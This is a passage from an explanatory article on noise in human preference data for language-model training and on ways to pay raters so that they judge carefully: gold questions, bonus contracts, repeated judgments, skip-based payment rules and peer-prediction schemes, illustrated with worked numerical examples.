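| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels barely affected the model's ability to rank answers, but the answers it wrote lost to the starting model's about two-thirds of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this loss to the large differences between chosen and rejected answers in HH_Golden, which make it easy for DPO to overfit to the wrong ones. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell and then recovered as the labels got worse, which is hard to explain and suggests that win rates are a somewhat erratic measure.

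These flips resemble a shortcut more than random flips do, because they consistently mislabel the same kinds of pair, but they don't always favour the longer answer. Xu and colleagues' main results compare them with clean labels rather than with the same number of random flips, so it isn't clear how much of the harm comes from the pattern.

Their remedy was to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong and correct for it during training. With 10% of labels flipped, this kept the win rate on HH_Golden at 89%. However, they designed the method to use length, which had helped determine the flips, whereas a buyer of real data doesn't know which shortcuts the raters used.

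The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Random errors reduce ranking accuracy only a little, especially when data is plentiful, but the harm to the trained model can be larger or smaller than the accuracy suggests. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), reward models trained on an AI's choices predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on people's choices (68% against 76% for helpful dialogue). Yet the language models trained with the AI-labelled reward models did about as well as the others on two tasks and better on a third. All of these experiments used models much smaller than today's best, which bad labels may affect differently.

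### Is a fifth of preference data wrong?

Papers on the subject often state that more than 20% of preference data is noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites four sources for this claim: *SLiC-HF*, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), *UltraFeedback* (2023) and *Llama 2*. All four measured how often a trained model failed to predict a person's choice, not how often raters make mistakes.

In *SLiC-HF* the models were wrong 27 to 29% of the time, and in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* 22 to 24%. Careless raters may have caused some of these errors, but others come from weak models or honest differences in taste. One of Meta's reward models for *Llama 2* agreed with raters on 90% of the pairs they marked as significantly different, but on only 55% of those they marked as nearly equal.

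Gao and colleagues give a separate range of 19 to 37% for noise from crowd workers. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), whose 58 raters were mostly graduate students, not crowd workers. Pairs of these raters agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when ties counted as a third option, so the range is their rate of disagreement.

The rate at which two raters disagree overstates how often each is wrong, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement. If all the pairs were equally hard and each rater departed from the majority 11% of the time, two raters would agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). So even if every disagreement came from a mistake, a 19% disagreement rate could mean an error rate of only about 11%.

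There is no reliable estimate of the share of preference judgments that raters make carelessly, and the share probably differs a great deal between datasets. Software estimates vary too much to settle the question. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program that flagged 1.4% of the labels in one dataset as suspicious, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in a collection based on Reddit votes. Such a program can't distinguish a careless choice from an honest but unusual one.

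### The raters who changed the harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changes 18.6% of harm verdicts, which seems to show that inconsistency leans in one direction. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the ratings for *PluriHarms* from 100 people recruited on Prolific, who each scored 150 requests to an AI model from 0 (harmless) to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, whose verdicts are the easiest to change.

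Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They called a rater inconsistent if their scores within a theme varied a lot compared with a random selection of their scores. They then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five raters per request and took a majority vote on whether the harm score passed 50.

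Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to be the sum of the two results. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%, and it meant discarding half of the raters, not just a few careless ones.

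The paper's other headline figure, a 13-point shift in the average harm score, is the difference between the two halves. Removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.5 points.

The inconsistent raters gave lower harm scores, but they weren't necessarily careless. Someone who scores a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 varies a lot within that theme, but may be reading more closely than someone who gives both 80. Ratings in a second dataset are harder to defend, since one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve one.

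### When to ask several raters about the same pair

A buyer with money for 3,000 judgments could collect one on each of 3,000 pairs, or three on each of 1,000 pairs and take the majority. Suppose that 75% of careful people prefer the better answer and the raters have an effort rate of 0.8. A single judgment then picks the better answer 70% of the time. The majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

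0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Majority votes give more accurate labels, but only a third as many. A label that is right with probability q carries a signal of 2q − 1, and its value to training grows roughly with the square of that signal. The total value is 3,000 × 0.4², or 480, for single judgments and 1,000 × 0.568², or about 323, for majority votes. If new pairs cost nothing, the buyer should spread the judgments over more pairs.

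New pairs often cost money, especially when an expert has to write the prompt or hold a long conversation with the model. In this example, the majority vote becomes the better use of money once a new pair costs about as much as one judgment. It also makes more sense when the buyer has run out of varied or relevant prompts, because more pairs then add little. In Shen and colleagues' tests, 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset.

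A buyer who does collect three judgments should usually train on all three, not just the majority label. A 2–1 vote suggests a closer call than a 3–0 vote, but the majority label is the same for both. Repeated judgments are also useful for test sets and gold questions, where one wrong label can penalize many honest raters.

Majority voting makes errors from shared shortcuts more common. In the earlier example, raters who favoured length picked the better but shorter answer only 30% of the time. A majority of three such raters would pick it 22% of the time.

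## Can bonuses for passing hidden checks restore quality?

A buyer can do little about careless judgments once they are in the data, so it makes sense to try paying raters to be careful. Buyers usually hide gold questions, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary pairs and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. In theory, a large enough bonus makes being careful worth the extra effort, at least on pairs that resemble the gold questions. There is hardly any evidence on whether this works for preference data.

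Preference projects use hidden checks, often to decide whose work to discard. *DARC* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing answers when people disagree, describes a rating procedure in which about 10% of items are checks. Some are gold questions, which have known answers, and others are attention checks, which only test whether the rater is reading. Raters who fail more than two attention checks, or stray too far from the known answer on more than a fifth of the gold questions, are removed, and others redo their work. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), attention checks made up 9.4% of the tasks in a training phase, and the project removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks.

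Because dropping a rater is drastic, a buyer needs stronger evidence to do it than to withhold a bonus. A buyer can also offer a bonus to raters who were planning to leave anyway.

### Choosing the gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for hidden checks. The answer must be nearly certain, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, no one can tell from a rater's choice how careful they were. The question must also look like the ordinary ones, or raters will save their effort for the checks. The paper's example of a pair that fails the first requirement is two long answers to "What is the history of the bed?" that cover much the same ground.

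To find suitable pairs, they run a trained reward model over the whole dataset. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each pair of scores into a probability P that people prefer the first answer, and the model's certainty is

certainty = 2 × |P − 1/2|

This is 0 when P is 50% and 0.98 when P is 99%. The buyer takes the pairs with the highest certainty and can have experts go through the shortlist. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because a small set is easier to game. (Raters can share the answers, a problem that a later section covers.)

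They tested the method on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model predicted the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs where its confidence was highest. Two other reward models gave similar results. One dataset, UltraFeedback, records GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, so it can't show that the method finds pairs on which people agree.

An accuracy of 90% is also too low for deciding who gets a bonus. If careful raters agree with each gold answer 90% of the time and must get at least nine out of ten right, only about 74% of them will earn the bonus. Buyers should therefore treat the expert review as essential.

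### A trial on Prolific

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 raters on Prolific and gave each one nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons through customs. The raters had to choose the safer answer in each pair. Two pairs were checks. Raters earned a base payment of 1, plus a bonus of 0.50 if they got both checks right. The amounts are apparently in pounds.

For 45 of the raters, the two checks were gold questions that the reward model had chosen. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Liu and colleagues then compared how well raters who passed the checks and raters who didn't did on the other seven pairs.

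| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed answers | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions distinguish good raters from poor ones better than instructions to pick a particular answer, such as the second one. This is plausible, since such an instruction tests only whether a rater has read it. In one pair, the instruction was to pick the more harmful answer. But the gaps differ by four points, less than a third of a question out of seven, and with only 45 raters in each group the difference could easily be chance.

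The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups were offered one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gold questions had a stronger influence on raters' behaviour, but the figures show only that these questions may have sorted raters better. To measure the effect of the bonus, they would have needed a third group with the same gold questions and no bonus, which would have cost about £45 for 45 more raters at these rates.

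The conditions were also unusually favourable. For each of the seven ordinary pairs, a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%, so the trial didn't test close calls. Some pairs were still debatable, such as one in which a user asked how to shame a political opponent during a debate and both answers gave advice. The raters were probably more careful than an unscreened crowd, because Prolific verifies its participants' identities and runs more than 110 checks on their work.

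The better evidence for bonuses comes from other kinds of tasks, such as the proofreading experiment in which an extra $1 for quality led people to find more typos. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of preference raters with and without a bonus.

### How large must the bonus be?

In an invented example, a batch of 100 judgments contains ten gold questions, and a rater must get at least nine right to earn the bonus. A careful judgment on a gold question is always right and a coin toss is right half the time. A rater with effort rate η therefore gets each one right with probability q = (1 + η)/2, and

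P(bonus) = q¹⁰ + 10q⁹(1 − q)

The first term is the chance of getting all ten right, and the second is the chance of getting exactly nine right. If η is 0.8, then q is 0.9, and the chance of a bonus is 0.35 + 0.39 = 0.74.

The rater weighs this against the time that carelessness saves. As in the earlier example, a careful judgment takes four minutes and a quick one takes 30 seconds. If the rater could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, each minute saved is worth 20 cents. The last two columns add the value of the time saved to the rater's expected bonus.

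| Effort rate η | Chance of the bonus | Value of time saved | Total with a $40 bonus | Total with an $80 bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | $0 | $40 | $80 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | $14 | $43 | $73 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | $35 | $45 | $55 |
| 0 | 0.01 | $70 | $70 | $71 |

Of the four options, a rater who cares only about money does best by tossing a coin every time when the bonus is $40, and by taking full care when it is $80.

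The larger bonus need not cost the buyer more. A careful rater earns $120 either from base pay of $80 and a $40 bonus, the same proportions as on Prolific, or from base pay of $40 and an $80 bonus. The second arrangement puts more of the pay at stake, but it is also harsher on honest raters, who lose two-thirds of their pay if they disagree with two faulty gold questions.

The buyer also has to limit how many batches each rater can do, or drop raters who fail the hidden checks. Otherwise, a rater who answers at random can finish a batch in 50 minutes, collect the $40 base pay and start another, earning $48 an hour, compared with $18 for a careful rater who gets the bonus every time.

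### Why raters ease off towards the pass mark

With the $80 bonus, the rater does slightly better by taking a little less than full care, because the pass mark allows one mistake. At an effort rate of 0.95, the chance of passing is still 98% and the time saved is worth $3.50, for a total of about $81.50.

*How Humans Help LLMs* analyses this problem with a standard economic model of contracts. The buyer announces a payment rule, and the rater then decides whether to accept the work and how careful to be. If w is the rater's pay, the two sides want to maximize

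Rater: G(w) − E(η)

Buyer: μ(η) − w

G is how much the rater values the pay. Each extra dollar adds a little less to G than the one before, so the rater prefers a guaranteed $60 to an even chance of $40 or $80. E is the burden of being careful, which grows with η, and μ is what the data is worth to the buyer. The rater accepts the work only if it is at least as attractive as the alternatives.

The buyer cannot see η, only the results of n checks, which depend partly on luck. If the buyer could see η, it could work out the effort rate at which a little more care is worth exactly what it costs, and pay a fixed sum to anyone who delivered it. Pay that depends on the checks is a gamble, so the rater wants extra money for taking it. This extra money grows with the variance of the pay and is the main reason the buyer does worse than in the ideal case.

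Under an all-or-nothing contract, the rater earns a bonus for passing at least a set number of checks. Taking a little more care raises the chance of a bonus most for a rater close to the pass mark, and hardly at all for one far above it, who will pass anyway. A rater far above the mark therefore eases off until doing so any further would lose as much in expected bonus as it would save in effort.

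With more checks, luck affects the rater's score less, so the rater needs a smaller safety margin above the effort rate that meets the pass mark on average. In the example with the $80 bonus, a rater with an effort rate of 0.8 gets 90% of the gold questions right on average. With ten gold questions, the rater does best at an effort rate of about 0.95. If the buyer makes the batch and the bonus ten times as large and requires 90 correct answers out of 100, the best effort rate falls to 0.90. At 900 out of 1,000, it is 0.84.

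Raters ease off when their odds of passing improve, but a buyer who foresees this can set a higher pass mark, so the data need not be poor. If raters kept the same level of care whatever the rule, their chance of missing a bonus they deserved would fall exponentially with the number of checks, n. Because they ease off, it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and so does the gap between the buyer's result and the ideal.

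Under a proportional contract, the rater earns a little for each check passed. One unlucky answer costs the rater little, good and bad luck average out, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no payment rule can shrink the gap at a faster rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the gap to a quarter of its size with proportional bonuses, but only to about 44% with all-or-nothing ones. Earlier economists found that all-or-nothing bonuses close the gap exponentially fast, but they assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort.

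These rates describe how quickly the gap shrinks but not its initial size, and with few checks a proportional bonus can be the more expensive one. In the example, the difference between full care and no care is worth $70 to the rater. A rater who tosses coins gets five of the ten gold questions right on average. Being careful gains them only five more, so the bonus must be at least $14 per correct answer. At that rate, a careful rater earns $140, and one who tosses coins earns $70 on average without taking any care. To keep the total at $120, the buyer would have to charge raters $20 to take part.

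An all-or-nothing bonus also gives the buyer a clear minimum standard, which Liu and colleagues consider an advantage. The choice between an all-or-nothing and a proportional bonus depends partly on how much raters dislike risk. If they cared only about their average pay, the right proportional bonus would reach the ideal with any number of checks. Raters could come close to this attitude when bonuses are small and paid daily, but that is less likely when a bonus makes up most of a month's income.

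### Asking the same rater twice

A buyer who pays for consistency on repeated pairs doesn't need to know the right answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the chance that a rater's two choices match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ (delta) allows for honest wavering. A fully careful rater contradicts an earlier choice with probability δ/2. If an expert redoes the judgments instead, the chance that the rater and the expert agree is

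P(agree) = 1/2 + ηc/2

The value of c depends on how clear the pairs are. It is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(r − 1/2), where p is the share of careful people who prefer the first answer and r is the chance that the expert does. If both are 0.9, c is 0.64. If both are 0.75, c is 0.25, because the expert often disagrees even with careful raters.

Both formulas have the same form, so 1 − δ and c measure how strongly the result of each kind of check depends on the rater's care. Repeats are more informative when 1 − δ is larger than c. The number of checks needed for a given precision is roughly inversely proportional to the square of this strength. The table compares four cases with an ideal check, whose strength is 1.

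| Kind of check | Strength | Checks needed, relative to an ideal check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats, if careful raters match 99% of the time | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Expert review of clear pairs (p = r = 0.9) | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| Repeats, if careful raters match 68% of the time | 0.36 | 7.7 |
| Expert review of middling pairs (p = r = 0.75) | 0.25 | 16 |

*How Humans Help LLMs* assumes the 99% figure in its main simulations of bonuses and finds that repeats usually bring the buyer closer to the ideal than expert review does. The advantage is largest on a safety dataset in which most preferences are close to an even split. The 68% figure comes from the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If those raters were careful throughout, repeats would still beat expert review on middling pairs but not on clear ones. If carelessness caused some of their contradictions, the true figure is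 higher than 68%.

The buyer can get more matches by repeating pairs sooner, but then raters may remember what they clicked. Each repeat costs only as much as an ordinary judgment. Some projects also use consistency to choose raters. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), for example, selected its three raters through a pilot study that tested their self-consistency and the quality of their work.

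A mismatch may also be due more to the pair than to the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people may have no real preference between two routine factual answers or two stock greetings, and they suggest using repeats to find the items that produce inconsistent ratings. A buyer who took money from raters for rating such items inconsistently would penalize them for having no preference.

### Paying raters to admit they aren't sure

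Raters who must answer every question will guess when they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that gives raters a reason to skip a question when their confidence is below a threshold T, which the buyer chooses. The rater's pay depends on gold questions, the hidden checks whose answers the buyer already knows. Each correct answer multiplies the pay by 1/T, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero or to a guaranteed minimum.

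If a rater thinks an answer has probability p of being right, giving it multiplies their expected pay by p/T, which is more than 1 only when p is above the threshold T. The rater therefore maximizes expected pay by answering when p is above T and skipping otherwise. Because the rater can't tell which questions are gold, this holds for every question in the batch.

In Shah and Zhou's example, the threshold T is 1/2 and there are three gold questions. The pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. A threshold of 1/2 would be useless for comparing two answers, because a random guess is right half the time. With a threshold of 3/4, the pay would start at 33.75 cents and rise to 45, 60 and 80 cents.

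Shah and Zhou prove that the multiplicative rule is the only one that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. It also pays random guessers less than any other rule that rewards honest skipping. If a buyer adds up a reward for each gold question, a guesser choosing between two answers averages half the maximum, or 40 cents out of 80. Under the multiplicative rule, a guesser must get every gold question right to earn anything, and so averages 10 cents with three gold questions and less than a tenth of a cent with ten.

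A rater who skips every question still gets the starting sum. Shah and Zhou show that this is unavoidable, because if skipping everything earned nothing, a rater who knew none of the answers would have to guess to earn anything.

Shah and Zhou tested the scheme on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription. For each task, 35 workers had ordinary questions and a fixed payment per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the multiplicative rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. The second and third groups made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar total cost. Skipping left less data, but when Shah and Zhou combined several workers' answers to multiple-choice questions by majority vote, the error rate under the skipping scheme was usually lower, often by half or more.

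Every worker who could skip questions was also paid under the new rule, so the improvement might have come from the "I'm not sure" button rather than the payment rule. Shah and Zhou doubted that workers would fully understand the rule in such short tasks, and expected that moderate changes to the payment amounts would make little difference.

The scheme also assumes that every question has one right answer, which makes it a poor fit for many preferences. A careful rater who agrees with each of ten gold answers 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of matching all ten. Raters would also skip close calls, which a buyer may most want people to judge. Skipping does less harm if the buyer would discard weak preferences anyway, as Anthropic did.

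Shah and Zhou consider risk less important than it is in the contract model. They argue that workers who do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day soon earn close to the average, whatever happens on any one task. This argument is reasonable when each task is worth a few tens of cents, but not when a rater's pay for the week depends on ten gold questions.

### How a careless rater can still pass

The two requirements for gold questions conflict. If most pairs in a dataset are close calls, a pair with an obvious answer stands out, and raters can safely guess on anything that looks hard. Suppose 30 of the 100 pairs in the earlier example are obvious, including all ten gold questions. A rater who judges those 30 carefully and guesses on the rest will pass every time. The $80 bonus and $49 worth of saved time come to $129, far more than the rater would earn by judging all 100 pairs carefully.

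To prevent this, a buyer needs harder gold questions, such as pairs with subtle planted faults. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 method by Oleson and colleagues that partly automates making these questions by altering items that already have trusted labels.

Letting a reward model choose the gold questions can also reward raters for repeating the model's mistakes. The model's confidence is highest on pairs that fit what it has learned, including its mistakes. If it learned to favour long answers, the longer answer may be the "right" one in nine of the ten gold questions. A rater who always picks the longer answer then earns the bonus, while a careful rater who disagrees with the model twice gets nothing. A model trained on the new data would learn the same bias. In the Prolific trial, the second reward model that confirmed the choice of gold questions wasn't an independent check, because it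 had been trained on the same dataset they came from.

Expert reviewers can remove some of these questions, and a buyer can include pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer. These pairs catch raters who use shortcuts the buyer has thought of, but not raters who let a chatbot choose.

Bonuses for consistency could do more harm than good. With a pass mark of 80%, a rater who always picks the longer answer earns the bonus every time, while a careful rater who matches 68% of their own earlier choices on average usually misses it. The bonus might lead raters who choose at random to follow a fixed rule instead, which is worse for the buyer. Repeated questions are therefore safer as a supplement to gold questions than as the sole basis for pay.

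Some buyers ask raters to explain their choices, a check that also works without a known right answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* required written reasons for 28% of judgments in its main phase. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, required them for every item and used a language model to flag vague ones. People then reviewed the raters with many flags, and the project deleted all the work of raters they confirmed were doing a poor job. Writing explanations makes random clicking much slower, but it takes up careful raters' time too, and a chatbot can write a specific, convincing reason for either answer.

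## Can raters be paid by comparing their answers with other raters' answers?

Gold questions work only if the buyer already knows some of the answers. When several people judge the same pair, the obvious alternative is to pay raters for agreeing with each other. This is cheap and easy to explain, but it can reward raters for misreporting their judgments.

In an invented example, a rater earns 10 cents for matching a randomly chosen rater who judged the same pair. The rater prefers the shorter answer but expects 80% of the others to choose the longer one. An honest vote earns 2 cents on average, while a vote for the longer answer earns 8 cents. Someone who always votes for the longer answer without reading either one also earns 8 cents. If everyone does this, everyone earns the full 10 cents, and anyone who goes back to voting honestly earns less.

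Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because no rater gains by being the only one to change, and the buyer can no longer learn from the votes what anyone prefers. Economists and computer scientists have designed many payment rules to avoid it, collectively called peer prediction.

### Paying for more than agreement

A rater's own opinion is evidence about what other people will think. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) built the original peer prediction method on this fact in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their example is about product reviews, but the same numbers work for comparing a new model with an old one. Suppose the new model is equally likely to be much better, so that 85% of raters prefer its answer, or slightly worse, so that 45% do. A rater who prefers the new model's answer should expect the next rater to prefer it too with a probability of 71%. For a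 rater who prefers the old model's answer, the probability that the next rater prefers the new one falls only to 54%. Since that is still more than half, a buyer who paid for agreement would give this rater a reason to lie and claim to prefer the new model's answer.

The buyer instead treats each report as a forecast of the next one. A report in favour of the new model counts as a forecast of 71% that the next rater will also favour it, and a report in favour of the old model counts as a forecast of 54%. The rater's pay depends on how accurate the forecast is. One suitable formula is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the next rater's actual report. These logarithms are negative, so the table adds $1.50 to each payment.

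| Rater's report | Next rater favours the new model | Next rater favours the old model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the new model | $1.16 | $0.26 |
| Prefers the old model | $0.88 | $0.72 |

A rater who prefers the old model now earns 81 cents on average by saying so and 75 cents by lying. Raters don't have to do this arithmetic. They report their choice and trust the buyer to calculate the payments correctly.

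However, the buyer has to know the 71% and the 54% in advance, which requires knowing how raters' opinions are related. Miller and colleagues discuss estimating this from past ratings, but new prompts and models may not resemble the old ones. The scheme also still has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone claims to prefer the new model, everyone earns $1.16, while honest raters average about 87 cents.

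Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to manage without this knowledge. Each rater makes a judgment and also predicts what share of the other raters will choose each answer. An answer then scores well if it is more common than the raters collectively predicted:

score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose the raters predict on average that 20% will choose the short answer, and 30% actually choose it. Those who chose it score ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who chose the long answer score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Raters also earn points for predicting accurately.

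Raters earn more by answering honestly because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. Raters who prefer the short answer might estimate that 30% of all raters prefer it, while those who prefer the long one might estimate 15%. The collective prediction falls in between, so people on each side expect the group to underestimate how common their own answer is. Prelec emphasizes that this is true even of people who believe they are in the minority.

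The truth serum suits a survey with hundreds of respondents better than preference data. The theory requires very many raters per question, but a laboratory often buys only one judgment per pair. Predicting percentages could also take raters as long as making the judgment. Other researchers have adapted the method for small groups, but raters earn the most when they all give the same answer in the version that *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) discusses.

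Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule asks only for judgments. It pays raters for agreeing, but subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

reward = agreement on this pair − agreement expected by chance

The first term is 1 if the two raters agree and 0 if they don't. The buyer estimates the second from other pairs that the two raters judged separately. Suppose each rater picks the new model's answer 60% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick the new model 36% of the time and the old one 16%, so they would agree on 52% of pairs. If they actually agree on 70%, they earn an average of 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18 per pair. If they both pick the new model every time, they always agree, but the expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

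Dasgupta and Ghosh also included effort in their model. They proved that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. If there is any chance that a pair also goes to a trusted rater who reports honestly and does better than a coin toss, careful, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium. The buyer needs to know very little beyond the fact that neither outcome is certain, and can scale up the rewards until the effort is worthwhile.

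The proof makes two assumptions that may not hold for preference data. The first is that each item has a right answer, which careful raters find more often than not. The second is that the items are interchangeable, like photographs to check for offensive content. Comparisons are not interchangeable, because the results of some help predict the results of others. If response A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C.

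### Paying for judgments that fit a ranking

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turned this complication into a payment rule. It needs three answers to the same prompt and three raters, each of whom judges one pair. Say Ann compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. Write s = 1 if a rater chooses the first answer named and s = −1 if the rater chooses the other. Then

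Ann's pay = s(Ann) × s(Ben) − s(Ann) × s(Cara)

Ann gains by matching Ben and loses by matching Cara. If she prefers A to B, this is a sign that A is good and B is weak. She should therefore expect Ben to match her, because C should do well against B, and Cara to differ from her, because C should do badly against A. The table shows Ann's pay when she chooses A.

| Ben's choice | Cara's choice | Ranking that fits all three | Ann's pay |
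| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C over B | A over C | A, C, B | 2 |
| C over B | C over A | C, A, B | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | A, B, C | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | None | −2 |

In the last row, the three judgments form a cycle, so Ann pays a penalty. Chen and colleagues show that the report with the highest expected pay is also the one most likely to form a consistent ranking with the other two judgments.

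Suppose Ann has a 60% chance of matching Ben and a 40% chance of matching Cara when she is honest. She then earns 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.4 points on average. If she reports the opposite of what she thinks, the chances swap and she loses 0.4 points. If she tosses a coin, she averages zero. If all three always choose the first answer named, Ann matches both of the others and earns exactly zero. The buyer can avoid negative payments by adding 2 points to each. (The paper suggests adding 1, which isn't enough.)

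Chen and colleagues assume that all raters draw their judgments from the same underlying pattern of preferences, and that nobody knows beforehand which answers are better. They also assume that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then an even larger majority prefers A to C. This is always true under the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, if A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, then 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 88% prefer A to C.

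Real preferences can violate this last assumption. People might agree that A is a slightly clearer version of B, and B a slightly clearer version of C, but disagree about A and C because A has lost some detail. In one of the paper's examples, the majorities are 90% for each of the first two comparisons and 60% for the third. Under the payment formula, honest raters would lose about 0.2 points per judgment and would do better by lying.

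When the assumptions hold, honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy pays more. But if all raters report the opposite of what they think, they earn as much as they would by being honest, because reversing every choice leaves the formula unchanged. Earlier theory shows that no payment rule can prevent this unless the buyer knows something about the likely answers. Reversed answers are probably a minor problem, since a buyer would notice a dataset in which gibberish usually beats good answers.

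The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which different raters follow different strategies. Some of these might pay more, though Chen and colleagues expect that they would require complicated coordination. Blind answering is still an equilibrium. If Ben and Cara answer blindly, Ann averages zero whatever she does, so she has no reason to read.

A buyer who normally collects one judgment on two answers would have to generate a third answer and pay for the extra comparisons. Chen and colleagues put the increase in comparisons at no more than sixfold, counting each pair in both orders. The buyer can also use the extra judgments as training data. A project like InstructGPT, where raters ranked several answers to each prompt, already has enough answers.

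### Sushi, pop music and the price of a point

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned from 100 randomly chosen comparisons. Their main test used 249 women aged 30 to 49 from similar parts of Japan, because people with similar backgrounds fit the theory better. With honest rankings, 76% of these women would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if every choice had been random.

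The selection made little difference. Of all 5,000 people, 78.5% had positive earnings, and the average was 0.14 points per comparison, the same as in the smaller group. The assumption that preferences add up held for only 69% of the sets of three sushi in the smaller group and 77% in the full dataset, so the rule can work on average even when its assumptions often fail.

However, more than a fifth of honest people would have had negative total earnings after 100 comparisons. Much of this is luck. A single payment typically differs from its average by about 1.4 points, so the average of 100 payments typically differs by about 0.14, which is as large as the average payment. Chance alone would put roughly 15% of people below zero. The others with negative earnings presumably have sushi preferences that differ from most people's.

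Chen and colleagues left effort out of their model, and including it makes the rule look expensive. In the earlier bonus example, a careful judgment took extra time that the rater valued at 70 cents. If an honest answer earns 0.4 points more than a coin toss, a point must be worth at least $1.75 to make care worthwhile, and pay for a single judgment would range from −$3.50 to $3.50. With the 0.14-point advantage found for sushi, a point would have to be worth $5, and pay would range from −$10 to $10. The buyer can set the average cost by adding or subtracting a fixed sum, but raters still bear the risk. The problem is worst for close calls, where a careful judgment earns the least because raters agree least.

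The paper also adapts the rule to social networks, where people tend to resemble their friends. A person gains by matching a friend and loses by matching someone who isn't a friend. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, where each person's answer was whether they had listened to a given artist. For Lady Gaga, honest answers earned an average of 0.37 points, and 76% of people had positive earnings. For the Beatles, the average was 0.14, and the rule worked less well for less popular artists. A buyer of preference data rarely knows who is friends with whom, but comparing similar people may help with a harder problem.

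### Raters with unusual tastes

Under these rules, raters don't necessarily lose money by holding a minority opinion on a pair. A rater who prefers the short answer can still earn more by saying so, because the rules compare answers with what the buyer or the group expected.

The trouble starts when a whole group of raters consistently wants something different. Suppose 80% of raters like detailed answers and 20% like brief ones, and that their preferences are exactly opposite. Within either group, the chances of matching Ben and Cara are 60% and 40%, as before. For a rater who likes brief answers, Ben and Cara will usually come from the other group, so the chance of matching Ben is

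0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%

and the chance of matching Cara is 56%. This rater loses 0.24 points per judgment by being honest and gains 0.24 by voting for answers they dislike. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of ranking phone features, where some customers want the newest technology and others want reliability. They think their assumption is reasonable for judging the quality of language models' answers, where people broadly agree, and unsafe for political opinions. But language models answer political questions too, and a lot of preference data concerns tone, length and what a model should refuse to discuss.

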